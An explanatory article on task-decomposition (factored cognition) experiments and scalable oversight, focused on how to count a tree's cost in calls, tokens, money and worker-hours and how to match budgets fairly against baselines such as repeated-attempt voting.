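# Equal-cost baselines and budget scaling in experiments on task decomposition

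## What decomposition experiments are meant to show

Factored cognition is a way of solving a hard problem by combining many small pieces of work, each done by a worker who does not see the whole problem. Ought, a non-profit research group, ran experiments on it with people from 2018 to 2020, and in 2025 and 2026 other researchers ran related tests with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The subject is part of AI safety because some proposals for supervising very capable AI systems would split a hard question into small ones that a person can handle. Those proposals only work if hard questions can be split this way, which experiments can test.

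Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's introductory page, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer. She can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but she can't give a good answer about a field of physics she has never heard of, because she has no time to learn it. Now suppose she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who are as capable and motivated as she is. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but they work so fast that she sees every answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each copy then gets 100 assistants, that makes a second step, and the process can continue. Ought wanted to know what such an arrangement could do and which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach.

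If everyone uses the full 15 minutes, one step of amplification takes 101 quarter-hours of work, or a little over 25 hours. Two steps take more than 2,500 hours, although the person at the top still spends only 15 minutes. So if one step produces a decent answer about physics, it is fair to compare that answer with what a single person could have produced in 25 hours with some textbooks.

### A small example

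Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates decomposition with a much easier question, "What is 351 × 5019?" The person who receives it asks for 300 × 5019 and gets back 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets back 250,950. Finally, she asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5,019, and replies with the answer, 1,761,669. Each sub-question goes to a different person, who sees only that sub-question, not the original question, and can ask sub-questions in turn.

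The original question and its sub-questions, at every level, form a tree, and the answers pass back up it. Each question is a node, so this tree has four nodes if nobody splits the work further. A worker is the person or model that handles a node. The node limit is the most a worker may use at one node, measured in minutes, words or tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). In most of Ought's writing, the node limit is 15 minutes.

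In a May 2018 talk, Ought explained that using a new person for each node, with a short time limit, keeps anyone from building up an understanding that never gets written down. Whatever the workers figure out is therefore in the tree's questions and answers, where other people can inspect it and a machine can learn to imitate it.

The drawback is that workers have to pass everything along explicitly, and a book is too long to include in a question. Ought addressed this with pointers, which are references to data that a worker can open or pass on unopened. A worker can then ask about a long book while seeing only a few sentences of it.

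With pointers and sub-questions, a tree can in principle run any computer program, for instance by having each worker carry out one step. Ought concluded that when a tree fails on a problem, the reason is that the workers, each with a short task, failed to come up with the right program, not that the framework couldn't run it. Multiplication doesn't pose this difficulty, since everyone learns the procedure at school. Most interesting questions have no such procedure, and the experiments with people study those questions.

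### Why this matters for supervising AI

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). One proposed answer is iterated distillation and amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) presented as iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In the amplification step, a person splits a question into sub-questions, several copies of a model answer them, and she combines the results. In the distillation step, the developers train the model to produce the combined answer in a single call. The improved model then becomes the helper in the next round. If all goes well, the final model approximates a huge team of people that no one had to assemble, and no person ever has to judge a task too large for her. But the model learns only from short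 steps, so the scheme requires that long thinking can be divided into such steps. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, call it a "strong assumption" that people can split every task into slightly easier ones.

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues tried their method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, which is encouraging for the training loop. But a hand-written algorithm split the problems in place of a person, so the results are not evidence about whether people can split real tasks, as they acknowledge.

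Ought's experiments with people addressed that gap, but even a complete success would leave open how to train a trustworthy model from the pieces. In a later note on its 2018 talk, Ought therefore described factored cognition as a research question and "not an approach to alignment on its own".

### The formal version

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* states the group's goal most exactly. A mechanism is scalable if its solutions improve as its resources increase. The resources are hours of human work and the quality of the machine-learning components. A solution is better if it better serves the interests of whoever posed the task. Typical tasks are explaining why a character in a book did something, or working out how to spend $100,000 to do the most good.

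To turn this into a problem about algorithms, Ought made three simplifying assumptions. Workers are well motivated, so incentives are not a concern. Each is available for about 15 minutes and then leaves for good. And they all have the same background knowledge, so a single worker, H, can stand for all of them. H studied computer science and has no other special knowledge beyond her instructions. She reads text at a terminal and types an answer before her time is up. Because she remembers nothing between calls, she behaves like a mathematical function from text to text.

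The mechanism is then an algorithm f(x, n). It takes a task x and a number n, makes at most n calls to H with any amount of ordinary computation in between, and returns a solution. The simplest version passes the task to H once:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only what H can solve in 15 minutes. Another version, again from Ought's taxonomy, is a relay. With three calls it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

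The formula reads from the inside out. The innermost worker sees the task, the number of calls still to come (two) and an empty starting point. She leaves notes for the next worker, who improves on them, and the last worker writes the answer. In a tree, each H can call further Hs, up to n calls for the whole tree. Each worker decides how much of her allowance a sub-question may use.

With this notation Ought could ask a very strong question. Is there one simple algorithm f such that, for every task x and every other method g, some number of calls n makes f(x, n) at least as good as g's solution? In symbols, with ≥ meaning "at least as good as":

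∃ f ∀ x ∀ g ∃ n : f(x, n) ≥ g(x)

The algorithm is chosen first, so the same one must be used for every task. The number of calls is chosen last, so it can depend on the task and the rival method, and it can be as large as necessary. For example, a tree that needs a million calls to match what one person does in an afternoon still counts as a success.

Ought said that this was not yet a crisp technical question, mainly because somebody has to decide whether one solution is at least as good as another. For a complex task, a person can't do that just by looking at the two solutions, because judging them is also a hard cognitive task. Another worry was what f and g may contain. If g contains the answer to a task, matching it on that task depends on knowing the answer, and an f with enough stored answers could do well without any real decomposition. Ought considered judging solutions by what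 we would expect to conclude if we thought about them for longer, but this is circular because it requires an account of ideal deliberation, which is more or less what the project was trying to build.

Experimenters avoid the problem by choosing questions with known answers. This lets them measure accuracy, but it also means that somebody with enough time or access could already solve the tasks. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the tasks that motivated the work, which nobody can yet solve or check.

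The factored cognition hypothesis is the informal claim that short and mostly context-free tasks can solve any cognitive problem to arbitrarily high quality if enough of them are combined in the right way. If it holds, H is above what Ought called a universality threshold. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the training scheme, includes the same idea. It assumes that someone above a certain level of general ability, given unlimited time and memory and assistants of similar intelligence, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, and that at least some human experts are above that level.

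Ought thought it reasonable to expect the hypothesis to be false. If it were true, a crowd of strangers with 15 minutes each could match any institution that humanity might ever develop. They could also do any task that normally takes years to learn, without any of them spending years learning it. I think the hypothesis can be read more as a direction for research than as a prediction. Ought defended it on roughly those grounds, arguing that aiming for unlimited scaling might lead to methods that scale well in practice before they hit a ceiling.

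### Reach and cost

People often confuse two questions about decomposition. The question of reach is whether a tree can attain a given quality at some budget, however large. The question of cost is whether it can do so with about the same amount of work as the alternatives. A tree that matched an expert but used fifty times the expert's hours would succeed on reach but fail on cost. Another tree might produce a mediocre answer with less work than any alternative, then stop improving as its budget grows.

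The formal question concerns only which problems decomposition can solve, and for training it may be the question that matters most. Christiano and colleagues require only that copies of a model working together answer at least a little better than one copy, however inefficient the collaboration is. If ten copies do 10 percent better than one, the model has something to learn from, and the next round starts from a slightly better model. They accepted that splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. Their toy experiments suggest that the extra computation need not be very large. Training with amplification took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions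 of solved examples.

I think cost still matters here, because the argument assumes that distillation works, so that a model can learn to give the tree's answer without running the tree. Evans and colleagues point out that it is not generally possible to compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call. Where compression fails, someone has to pay to run the tree. Ought also had in mind a use that involves no training, in which people who care about a question could buy a better answer by paying for more hours of work. These buyers would want to know whether the same money could buy a better answer elsewhere.

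Ought's early plan also had two stages. According to the 2018 talk, the group would first ask whether factored cognition can match what one person achieves by working for a long time, on essentially all important tasks. If it could, the group would then see what happens with more work-hours, and whether sufficiently large trees could do better than other systematic approaches.

For the first stage, Ought looked for problems that seemed likely to be hard to split. Some puzzles are solved only after a night's sleep. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook requires concepts and habits that a reader has formed on the earlier ones. Someone checking a politician's claim may rely on a sense of the evidence that is hard to put into words. In each case, one person working on the whole problem keeps something in mind from hour to hour. If the problem is split into a tree of subtasks, the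 workers have to write it down or do without it.

The second stage involves budget scaling, and Ought (2020) still hoped to show that accuracy improves as trees get deeper. However, the two stages correspond only loosely to reach and cost, because both allow the tree as much work as it needs and neither requires the baseline to have the same budget. Experimenters have to design the comparison to be at equal cost, starting with their choice of baseline.

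Decomposition experiments commonly use one of three baselines. An unassisted worker is a person or model of the same kind as those in the decomposition tree who answers the whole question alone. An expert has the relevant skill and full access to the material, like the people in Ought's 2020 study who read entire film reviews and supplied the correct verdicts on claims about them. A full-context model receives all the material at once and answers without splitting the task. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested such a model, which could use the entire reasoning budget that a team of models had to share.

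## Counting what a tree costs

An experimenter has to decide what to count before she can give a tree and its baseline the same budget. The usual measures are worker-hours, calls, tokens, money and elapsed time. A tree can use little by one measure and a lot by another, as a small invented example shows.

A root question with three sub-questions, each of which has three sub-questions of its own, forms a tree of 13 nodes. Nine are leaves, where the worker just answers the question. The other four (the root and its three children) are inner nodes, where someone has to write the sub-questions and later combine the answers. If a call is one stint of work at one node, each inner node takes two calls and each leaf takes one, for a total of 17.

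If people do the work and each call takes 90 seconds, the tree uses 25.5 worker-minutes. With enough people working in parallel, the answer arrives after 7.5 minutes, because the calls fall into five rounds. One person writes three questions, three people write nine more, nine people answer those, three people combine the answers, and one person writes the final answer.

Suppose a language model does the work instead, reading 600 tokens and writing 150 in each call. The baseline is a single call to a full-context model that reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000.

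| Unit | Tree | One full-context call | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Input tokens | 10,200 | 8,000 | 1.28 |
| Output tokens | 2,550 | 1,000 | 2.55 |
| All tokens | 12,750 | 9,000 | 1.42 |
| Money, in input-token prices, if output costs five times as much | 22,950 | 13,000 | 1.77 |

The overhead ratio is the tree's total work divided by the work that one person or model needs for the same question. Here it ranges from 1.28 to 17, so a ratio reported without its unit means very little.

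### What each unit leaves out

Calls are convenient to count because an experimenter can often work out the number in advance. But a call with a one-sentence prompt counts the same as a call with a book-length prompt. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared methods for getting better answers from language models, with at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. In debate, six copies of a model answer a question, then revise their answers in two more rounds after reading what the others wrote, for a total of 18 calls. A much simpler method asks the model 20 separate times and takes the most common answer. The two methods use about the same number of calls, but debate uses far more tokens because the copies have more to read in every round.

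Wang and colleagues preferred to count total tokens, input plus output. This is reasonable when input and output tokens have the same price, which they said was true of many services in 2024. It isn't true of the leading models now. Token counts are also hard to compare across models, because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model costs far more than one from a small model.

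Counting worker-hours gives everyone's time equal weight, even though skill and pay vary. Ought's *Foundations*, a progress report on its early experiments with people, describes one called Relay, in which participants took turns on mathematical programming puzzles, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. Ought found that skill varied so much that some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles even without splitting the work, which made it hard to tell whether splitting had caused a failure. Twenty hours from specialist lawyers also costs far more than twenty hours from students, though the number of worker-hours is the same.

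Elapsed time depends on how many workers are free. If only three people are available for the example tree, they need three rounds to answer the nine leaves, so the tree takes 10.5 minutes instead of 7.5, though the total work is still 25.5 worker-minutes. When models do the work, a tree can finish before a single full-context call that uses less compute. Each path through the tree has five calls in sequence, which write 750 tokens in total, while the full-context call writes 1,000. At 50 tokens a second, ignoring the delay before each call starts, the tree takes 15 seconds and the single call takes 20.

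### Token prices at the end of 2026

Money seems to solve the problem of adding up different kinds of work, and for language models the calculation is simple. OpenAI multiplies the numbers of input tokens, cached input tokens (text the service has recently processed and stored) and output tokens by their respective rates and adds the results. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. At these rates, the example tree costs 18.4 cents and the full-context call costs 10.4 cents.

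The ratio of output price to input price varies between models. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a ratio of more than eight. At those prices, the tree in the example would cost 1.93 times as much as the baseline, up from 1.77 at a ratio of five, because the tree produces more output per input token than the baseline does.

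Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the company bills these thinking tokens as output even when it doesn't return the text. Developers see a summary at most, so an experimenter who counts the words in her transcripts will underestimate the bill. On some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, she can't turn thinking off. If each call in the example tree also produced 300 thinking tokens and the full-context call produced 2,000, output would rise to 7,650 tokens for the tree and 3,000 for the baseline, and the tree would cost 2.11 times as much as the baseline.

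Thinking also complicates the node limit. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model determines on each request whether to think and for how long. An effort setting can steer it toward more or less thinking but doesn't fix the amount. An experimenter who wants a firm limit has to cap the total output, which includes both the thinking and the answer. If the cap is too low, the model may reach it before finishing its reply.

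Caching makes repeated input cheaper. For most models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour, and a tenth of the normal price each time a later call reads it. For Claude Fable 5.2, a read costs a fortieth of the normal price. Caching can help a baseline more than a tree. One baseline is to ask the full-context model the whole question ten times and take a vote. In the example, the ten attempts cost $1.04 without caching and 49 cents with it, since the model reads the same 8,000 tokens every time. Nodes in a tree mostly read different text and may share only their instructions.

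A tree can lose even that saving if a person takes more than five minutes to answer a sub-question, because the cheaper kind of cache then expires. Anthropic warns that changing the effort setting between calls also invalidates the cache, so a tree that uses high effort at the root and low effort at the leaves may be charged the full input price again.

Some charges apply to every call, so a tree incurs them many times. When a model has access to any tool, such as one for opening documents, Anthropic adds instructions to each request. On Claude Opus 5.5 these usually take 286 input tokens, not counting the tool descriptions. Over 17 calls that adds 4,862 tokens, which increases the tree's input by almost half. The single call includes the instructions only once, so the input ratio rises from 1.28 to 1.82.

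Splitting a very long prompt can make it cheaper to process. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs five times as much per token once a prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens. Reading a 110,000-token document in one call costs 5.5 cents, while reading it in two halves costs 1.1 cents. Anthropic's larger current models don't have this price increase, so for the same token counts, a tree might be cheaper than a full-context call on one model and more expensive on another.

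Experimenters can also trade money against elapsed time. OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible requests if the customer accepts a two-hour completion window. At this price, a single call could take up to two hours, and the example tree could take up to ten because it has five rounds. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode that generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second.

Finally, a tree may use a cheaper model than its baseline. If Claude Haiku 5.5 ran all 17 calls in the example, the tree would use 1.42 times as many tokens as one call to Claude Fable 5.2 but cost about a forty-fifth as much, less than a quarter of a cent compared with 10.4 cents. That might be a good reason to use the tree, but most of the saving would come from the choice of model. To learn what splitting contributes, the experimenter would also have to give Haiku the full-context question.

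### When the baseline works in rounds

Token use is easiest to count when the baseline is a single full-context call. But many current systems are agents, which work in rounds. In each round, the model searches or opens a file, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Unless the agent discards something, it rereads everything so far every time, so total input would grow with the square of the number of rounds.

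*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) reports that in 6,567 real sessions, mostly of coding work, input grew as the number of rounds to the power of about 1.39 instead of 2, because the agents shorten their own records as they go. Doubling the number of rounds therefore multiplies the input by about 2.6. Delegating also adds text, since the agents used about 2,640 characters to brief a helper and got about 5,054 back.

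He combined these measurements in a formula. Suppose a task involves N findings, such as facts looked up or files read, and each agent in the tree takes in b items. If M is the number of agents, the input cost in characters is:

T = M × v × b^a + (M − 1) × c

Here v is the average size of a finding (4,194 characters), a is the measured power (1.39), and c is the size of one briefing and its reply (7,694 characters). With 100 findings, a single agent has M = 1 and b = 100, which gives about 2.6 million characters. If it gives ten findings to each of ten helpers, M is 11 and b is 10, and the total falls to about 1.2 million, less than half as much. In the earlier example, the tree used more calls, tokens and money than its baseline because that baseline read its material only once.

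The formula leaves out output tokens and waiting time, as He acknowledges. It also covers only cost, so it doesn't account for some findings being lost when helpers summarise them.

### Passing a budget down the tree

These counts describe a tree after it has finished. While it is still growing, it has to stay within its budget even though no worker can see the whole tree. Ought proposed giving each node its own budget. A worker who asks a sub-question sets the most that it may use. The answer comes back with a record of what it actually used, and only that amount comes off the worker's budget.

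Suppose the person who receives "What is 351 × 5019?" has a budget of ten calls. Her own work counts as one, which leaves nine. She asks for 300 × 5019 and allows up to four calls for it. The person who receives that question answers it directly, using one call, so the first person has eight left instead of five. If her other two sub-questions also take one call each, she finishes with six calls unspent, and the whole tree has used four.

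In general, if she has B calls left, the cap c she sets for a sub-question can't be more than B. If answering it uses u calls, where u is at most c, she has B − u left. The same rule applies at every node below her, so the whole tree can never use more than the root's original budget. If she asks several sub-questions at once, their caps must add up to no more than she has left, because each might use its full cap. With nine calls left, for example, she can't give two simultaneous sub-questions a cap of nine each.

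Under this rule every tree has both a budget and an amount spent, and the two can differ greatly. An experimenter can compare methods by budget, which lets each spend up to the same amount, or by spending, which measures what each actually consumed. Recording both lets readers make either comparison.

Ought used budgets of this kind in Mosaic, its web app for experiments in which people build trees. Each workspace (the page that a worker sees at a node) generally had a budget of 90 seconds, and workers could pass time on to sub-questions. Ought reported that participants had no settled norm about whether to use all the time given to their part of the tree or return what they couldn't use well. If people tend to use it all, the recorded cost mostly measures how much time the worker above them chose to give.

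The 90-second limit also made people frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting text, for instance to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. That seems sensible, but it doesn't limit the hours people spend, so the experimenter still has to time them.

Ought also considered trees whose nodes stay open after giving an answer, so that workers can return and improve it. It tentatively suggested giving each sub-question a small share of the budget at first and increasing it later, which would signal that the node needs another visit. A tree like this has no natural end, so any report of its cost needs to include when the experimenter stopped it.

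### The clock while a worker waits

A worker at an inner node has nothing to do until her sub-answers arrive. In theory, Ought could assume they arrive immediately, but with real people they don't. If her clock kept running while she waited, the whole tree would have to finish within her 15 minutes. Ought listed three ways to avoid this.

One option is to pause the worker's clock while she waits for answers, but she can keep thinking about the question in the meantime. If she has a 15-minute limit and waits 20 minutes for each of three answers, she has up to 75 minutes to think, although her clock shows only 15. Ought objected that this breaks one of the project's main constraints.

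Another option is to pause the clock and also bring in a new person after each sub-call. Anything the previous worker had in mind but didn't write down is lost. Ought preferred this option and thought the loss was probably acceptable if workers could leave notes. This raises the count because one node takes several stints, and each new worker spends part of their stint reading what someone else has already read.

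The remaining option is for the worker to write a simple program that will combine the answers, then leave before they arrive. Each node takes only one stint of human work. This is fine for adding up three numbers, but if one of the answers is nonsense, nobody is at that node to notice. Any further human judgment has to happen at a new node.

The 17-call count assumes that a new person combines the answers. The other rules give different totals for the same 13 nodes, if each worker still has 90 seconds:

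| Clock rule | Human stints | Minutes on the clock | Minutes of waiting | Elapsed minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the clock, keep the worker | 13 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Pause the clock, replace the worker | 17 | 25.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Leave a program | 13 | 19.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

In the first row, each inner worker has 90 seconds in total for both of her jobs, though only the time she spends working counts as a stint. The usual count leaves out waiting time. If it were included, keeping the same worker would use 27 worker-minutes, more than any other option.

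Experimenters face a similar choice with language models. When a Claude model requests outside information, the experimenter can return the result with an encrypted copy of the model's earlier reasoning, as Anthropic describes. The model then continues where it stopped, like a worker whose clock was paused. Alternatively, the experimenter can give a fresh call only the written workspace, as if bringing in a replacement worker. A model does no thinking while it waits, so resuming it adds no uncounted work. But resuming it does carry over reasoning that other workers can't read, which factored cognition is supposed to work without.

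### Work that often goes uncounted

Published costs often cover only the calls that led to the final answer, which can leave out a lot of work.

A call count doesn't always include the work of building the tree. It does in the 17-call tree, where workers write the sub-questions themselves, but not when the experimenter or another model designs the tree beforehand. In the toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues, someone had to write the algorithm that split the problems. Coordination also takes time. Ought at first thought human managers would assign workers to nodes, but the job was harder than expected and the group automated it.

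Some trees contain arguments and rebuttals, with workers judging small parts of the dispute. Whoever writes a rebuttal may need to read all the material first, and counting only the judges' time would then leave out most of the reading. The experimenter may also collect several judgments at each node to reduce the effect of one person's mistake. Collecting three for every call in the example would raise the total from 17 calls to 51.

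The total should also include abandoned branches and failed attempts. In Relay, participants made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, spent about 47 hours in total, and solved four. That is nearly 12 hours per solved puzzle. Counting only the successful chains of notes would give a much lower figure. A baseline should include failed attempts too, since people working alone also give up on puzzles.

Training is harder to allocate. Ought ran seven hour-long sessions with Mosaic, which took about 50 hours of participants' time, including some spent discussing strategy. It concluded that it needed a fairly stable group that could become good at splitting questions. Counting all of that group's practice toward the first question they answer would be unfair, but leaving it out would ignore the time it took them to become experts. The same problem arises with a model trained specially for its role in a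 tree. It is simplest to list the training cost separately, along with the number of questions it served. For example, $10,000 of training adds $10 per question if it serves 1,000 questions, but only a cent per question if it serves a million.

The oracles' work may be the least obvious omission from the count. Ought introduced oracles because reading-comprehension questions took far longer in Mosaic than they take one person alone. Oracles were people with full background information and unlimited budgets who answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative about whether decomposition works, leaving the more interesting ones to ordinary participants.

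This is a sensible way to use scarce hours if the aim is to find out whether people can handle the difficult nodes, but it makes the cost figures hard to interpret. If an oracle answers one of the root's three sub-questions in the example, she replaces five calls, and the tree appears to use only 12, even though she may have read the entire text to answer. The experimenter could record the oracle's actual time, including the reading, and could also estimate how long workers would have spent on the missing branch, here 7.5 worker-minutes. The first figure reflects the time actually spent in the experiment, and the second is closer to the time a complete tree would take. We still wouldn't know whether ordinary workers would have found the same answer.

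### The overseer's time and the machine's tokens

In scalable oversight, the overseer's time is the scarce resource, so a good method may use many more tokens in order to save it.

If an overseer handles the root's two calls in the example and a model handles the other 15, she spends three minutes and the model's calls cost 16.2 cents. If the full-context model answers instead, its call costs 10.4 cents, and she checks the answer by reading all 8,000 tokens of material, roughly 6,000 words, which would take about 25 minutes. The tree costs about 6 cents more in tokens but saves her 22 minutes, which are worth $11 at $30 an hour. The extra token cost therefore hardly matters if the short check is as reliable as the long one. Accuracy measurements are needed to determine whether it is.

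Researchers could add the overseer's time and the tokens together in dollars, but the total can mislead. Only a few people may have the knowledge to oversee a particular task, and paying more won't necessarily produce more of them. Token prices are also changing much faster than wages. It is better to report hours and tokens separately and let readers decide how many tokens an hour of the overseer's time is worth.

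### What a cost report should contain

The best protection against a misleading unit is to publish the raw counts in all of them. A report for the oversight example could look like this:

| Item | Tree with an overseer at the root | Full-context answer that the overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 17 (2 human, 15 model) | 1 model call and 1 human check |
| Uncached input tokens | 9,000 | 8,000 |
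| Cached input tokens read or stored | 0 | 0 |
| Output tokens, including thinking | 2,250 | 1,000 |
| Overseer's minutes | 3 | 25 |
| Other workers' minutes, with skill and pay | 0 | 0 |
| Elapsed minutes | About 3.2 | About 25.3 |
| Budget allowed | 17 calls | 1 model call, 25 minutes of checking |
| Oracle answers and minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Abandoned work, included in the counts above | 0 | 0 |
| Setup and training, listed separately | 0 | 0 |
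| Token cost | 16.2 cents | 10.4 cents |
| Model and prices | Claude Fable 5.2, $8 and $40 per million, 1 December 2026 | Same |

The report should include rows with zeros, because a missing row could mean either that the amount was zero or that nobody recorded it. If people other than the overseer work at the nodes, the report should also state the clock rule. A tree that uses several models needs separate token counts for each.

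Prices need dates because they change quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* notes that the previous version cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, a quarter more than the current one. Google has announced that the prices of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 to $1.50 for input and from $3.75 to $7.50 for output. An experiment that ran across that date could therefore cost twice as much in its second half with no change in method. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) is convenient to cite because it states the date from which its prices apply, 31 August 2026. If a report also includes the raw counts, readers can recalculate the cost at their own prices.

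## Matching budgets fairly

An equal-cost baseline answers the same questions as the tree by a different method, using the same total budget. To define one exactly, the experimenter has to specify the questions, the alternative method, the unit for measuring budgets, and the rule for deciding whether two budgets are equal. The unit affects how large the tree's budget looks, and the rule can change which method performs better.

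### Three rules for matching

Let t(q) be what the tree spends on question q, and b(q) what the baseline spends. Experimenters mostly use one of these rules:

- Equal caps: t(q) ≤ C and b(q) ≤ C for every question. Each method may spend up to C and may stop earlier.
- Equal average spending: t(q) and b(q) have the same average over the whole set, but can differ on any one question.
- Equal spending on each question: b(q) = t(q) for every question.

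In an invented example with 100 questions, half easy and half hard, the tree uses 4 calls on each easy question and 16 on each hard one, for a total of 1,000 calls, and gets 70 questions right. One baseline is repeated attempts, which has a model answer the whole question several times and uses the most common answer. By default, it makes the same number of attempts on every question. The other baseline is a single agent that makes one call per round and stops when it has an answer. It needs two calls for an easy question and continues on a hard one for as long as it can.

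| Rule | Tree | Repeated attempts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps (at most 16 calls per question) | 70 | 73 | 69 |
| Equal average (1,000 calls for the set) | 70 | 67 | 72 |
| Equal on each question (4 if easy, 16 if hard) | 70 | 64 | 69 |

Under the cap, repeated attempts uses 1,600 calls, 60 percent more than the tree, and wins by getting nearly all the easy questions right. With 1,000 calls for the whole set, repeated attempts gets only ten tries per question, and the single agent wins because the calls it saves on easy questions let it use 18 on each hard one. If both baselines must use the same number of calls as the tree on each question, the agent can't shift calls from easy questions to hard ones, repeated attempts gets only four tries at an easy question, and the tree wins.

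All three rules have legitimate uses. Someone who will pay at most a dollar per answer should compare methods under equal caps, and someone with a fixed monthly bill should compare them at equal average spending. Equal spending on each question comes closest to isolating the effect of splitting, since no method can spend less on some questions to spend more on others. But the baseline's budget then depends on the tree's estimate of how hard each question is, which can help a baseline that can't estimate difficulty and hurt one that estimates it well. Publishing the spending on each question lets readers check the result under the other two rules.

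### When budgets don't come out equal

An exact match is often impossible because attempts come in whole numbers. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the 17-call tree costs 18.4 cents. With caching, two full-context attempts cost about 16.2 cents and three cost about 20.3 cents.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule that doesn't need exactly equal budgets. A multi-agent system (several model calls that read one another's output, as a tree's do) gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much budget. A baseline that used no more budget and did at least as well rules out a gain. Any other result is inconclusive. In the example, if the tree beats three attempts, the gain is real, because three attempts use more budget than the tree. If one attempt does as well as the tree, there is no gain at this budget. If the tree beats two attempts but loses to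 three, the result is inconclusive.

The rule also changes how to read the table above. Under equal caps, the tree beats the single agent by one question but gets no credit, because the agent used only 900 calls. Under equal averages, the tree gets credit for beating repeated attempts, though the single agent did better than both.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that could be matched: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and the use of outside tools. No experiment can hold all six equal, so the experimenter declares which ones she will match before looking at any results. The matching rule has to hold for each chosen resource separately.

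### Repeated attempts

Every tree should have to do better than repeated attempts at the whole question on the same budget, because anyone can use the budget that way without design work or a theory of how to split the question. If a tree does no better than a vote among people or models who each tried the whole question, splitting it has added nothing except perhaps a record that is easier to inspect. With people, each attempt needs a new person, since someone who has already tried will remember her answer.

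Voting has a limit that a larger budget can't remove. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60 percent of the time, a vote of 5 is right about 68 percent of the time and a vote of 21 about 83 percent. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same votes are right about 32 and 17 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that the result converges to the right answer if the model's accuracy on the question is above 50 percent, and to the wrong answer if it is below. When wrong attempts scatter over many different answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. Accuracy over a whole dataset still tends to rise smoothly, because the questions differ in difficulty. A tree can help most on the questions where voting converges to the wrong answer.

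Voting also requires answers that can be counted. For essays or plans, someone has to pick the best attempt or merge several, and the baseline's budget should include that work.

How many attempts does a given budget buy? Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works this out for a debate among K copies of a model that lasts T rounds. Suppose each attempt reads a prompt and writes an answer, and the answer makes up a fraction r of its tokens. The number of attempts that use as many tokens as the debate is:

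k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

The first part counts each call as one attempt. The rest counts the K − 1 answers that each of the K copies also reads in every round after the first. Wang and colleagues tested a debate with K = 6 and T = 3. If r is 0.2, as in the calls of the 13-node tree, that debate's 18 calls use as many tokens as 30 independent attempts. Matching the number of calls would then give the baseline only 18 attempts, which use 60% of the debate's tokens.

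Sometimes the system being tested already contains a baseline. In experiments by Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, five copies of a model answered separately and then debated. Taking a vote on the opening answers uses less compute than the debate, which has to generate those answers first. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, the debate 71.5 percent and the vote 74.7 percent. The debate looks like a 4.5-point improvement when compared with a single answer, but the discussion lowered accuracy by about three points relative to the vote.

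### What voting did to earlier claims

Wang and colleagues made this argument systematically in 2024, using seven reasoning strategies, five datasets and five models, including GPT-4. Their simple baseline was chain-of-thought with voting, in which a model reasons step by step in repeated attempts and a vote decides the final answer. The other strategies were debate, Reflexion (the model criticises its answer and tries again), Plan and Solve, Least to Most, Progressive Hints (earlier answers become hints for later ones) and Tree of Thoughts. Least to Most is closest to factored cognition because it breaks a question into simpler ones before answering.

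At equal budgets, the baseline was "remarkably competitive" and usually won. Much of the published advantage of the more complex strategies came from using larger budgets. Debate and Reflexion could get worse with a larger budget. In debate, the answers became less varied from round to round, so the copies could converge on the same mistake, whereas independent attempts stayed varied.

There were two exceptions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, Plan and Solve with voting did better than ordinary voting. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four given numbers, Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 beat every other method by a wide margin. The other methods stopped improving early, so a bigger budget wouldn't have let them catch up. With the weaker GPT-3.5, however, Tree of Thoughts did much worse than voting. A structured search seems to need a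 model that can judge which partial solutions are worth continuing.

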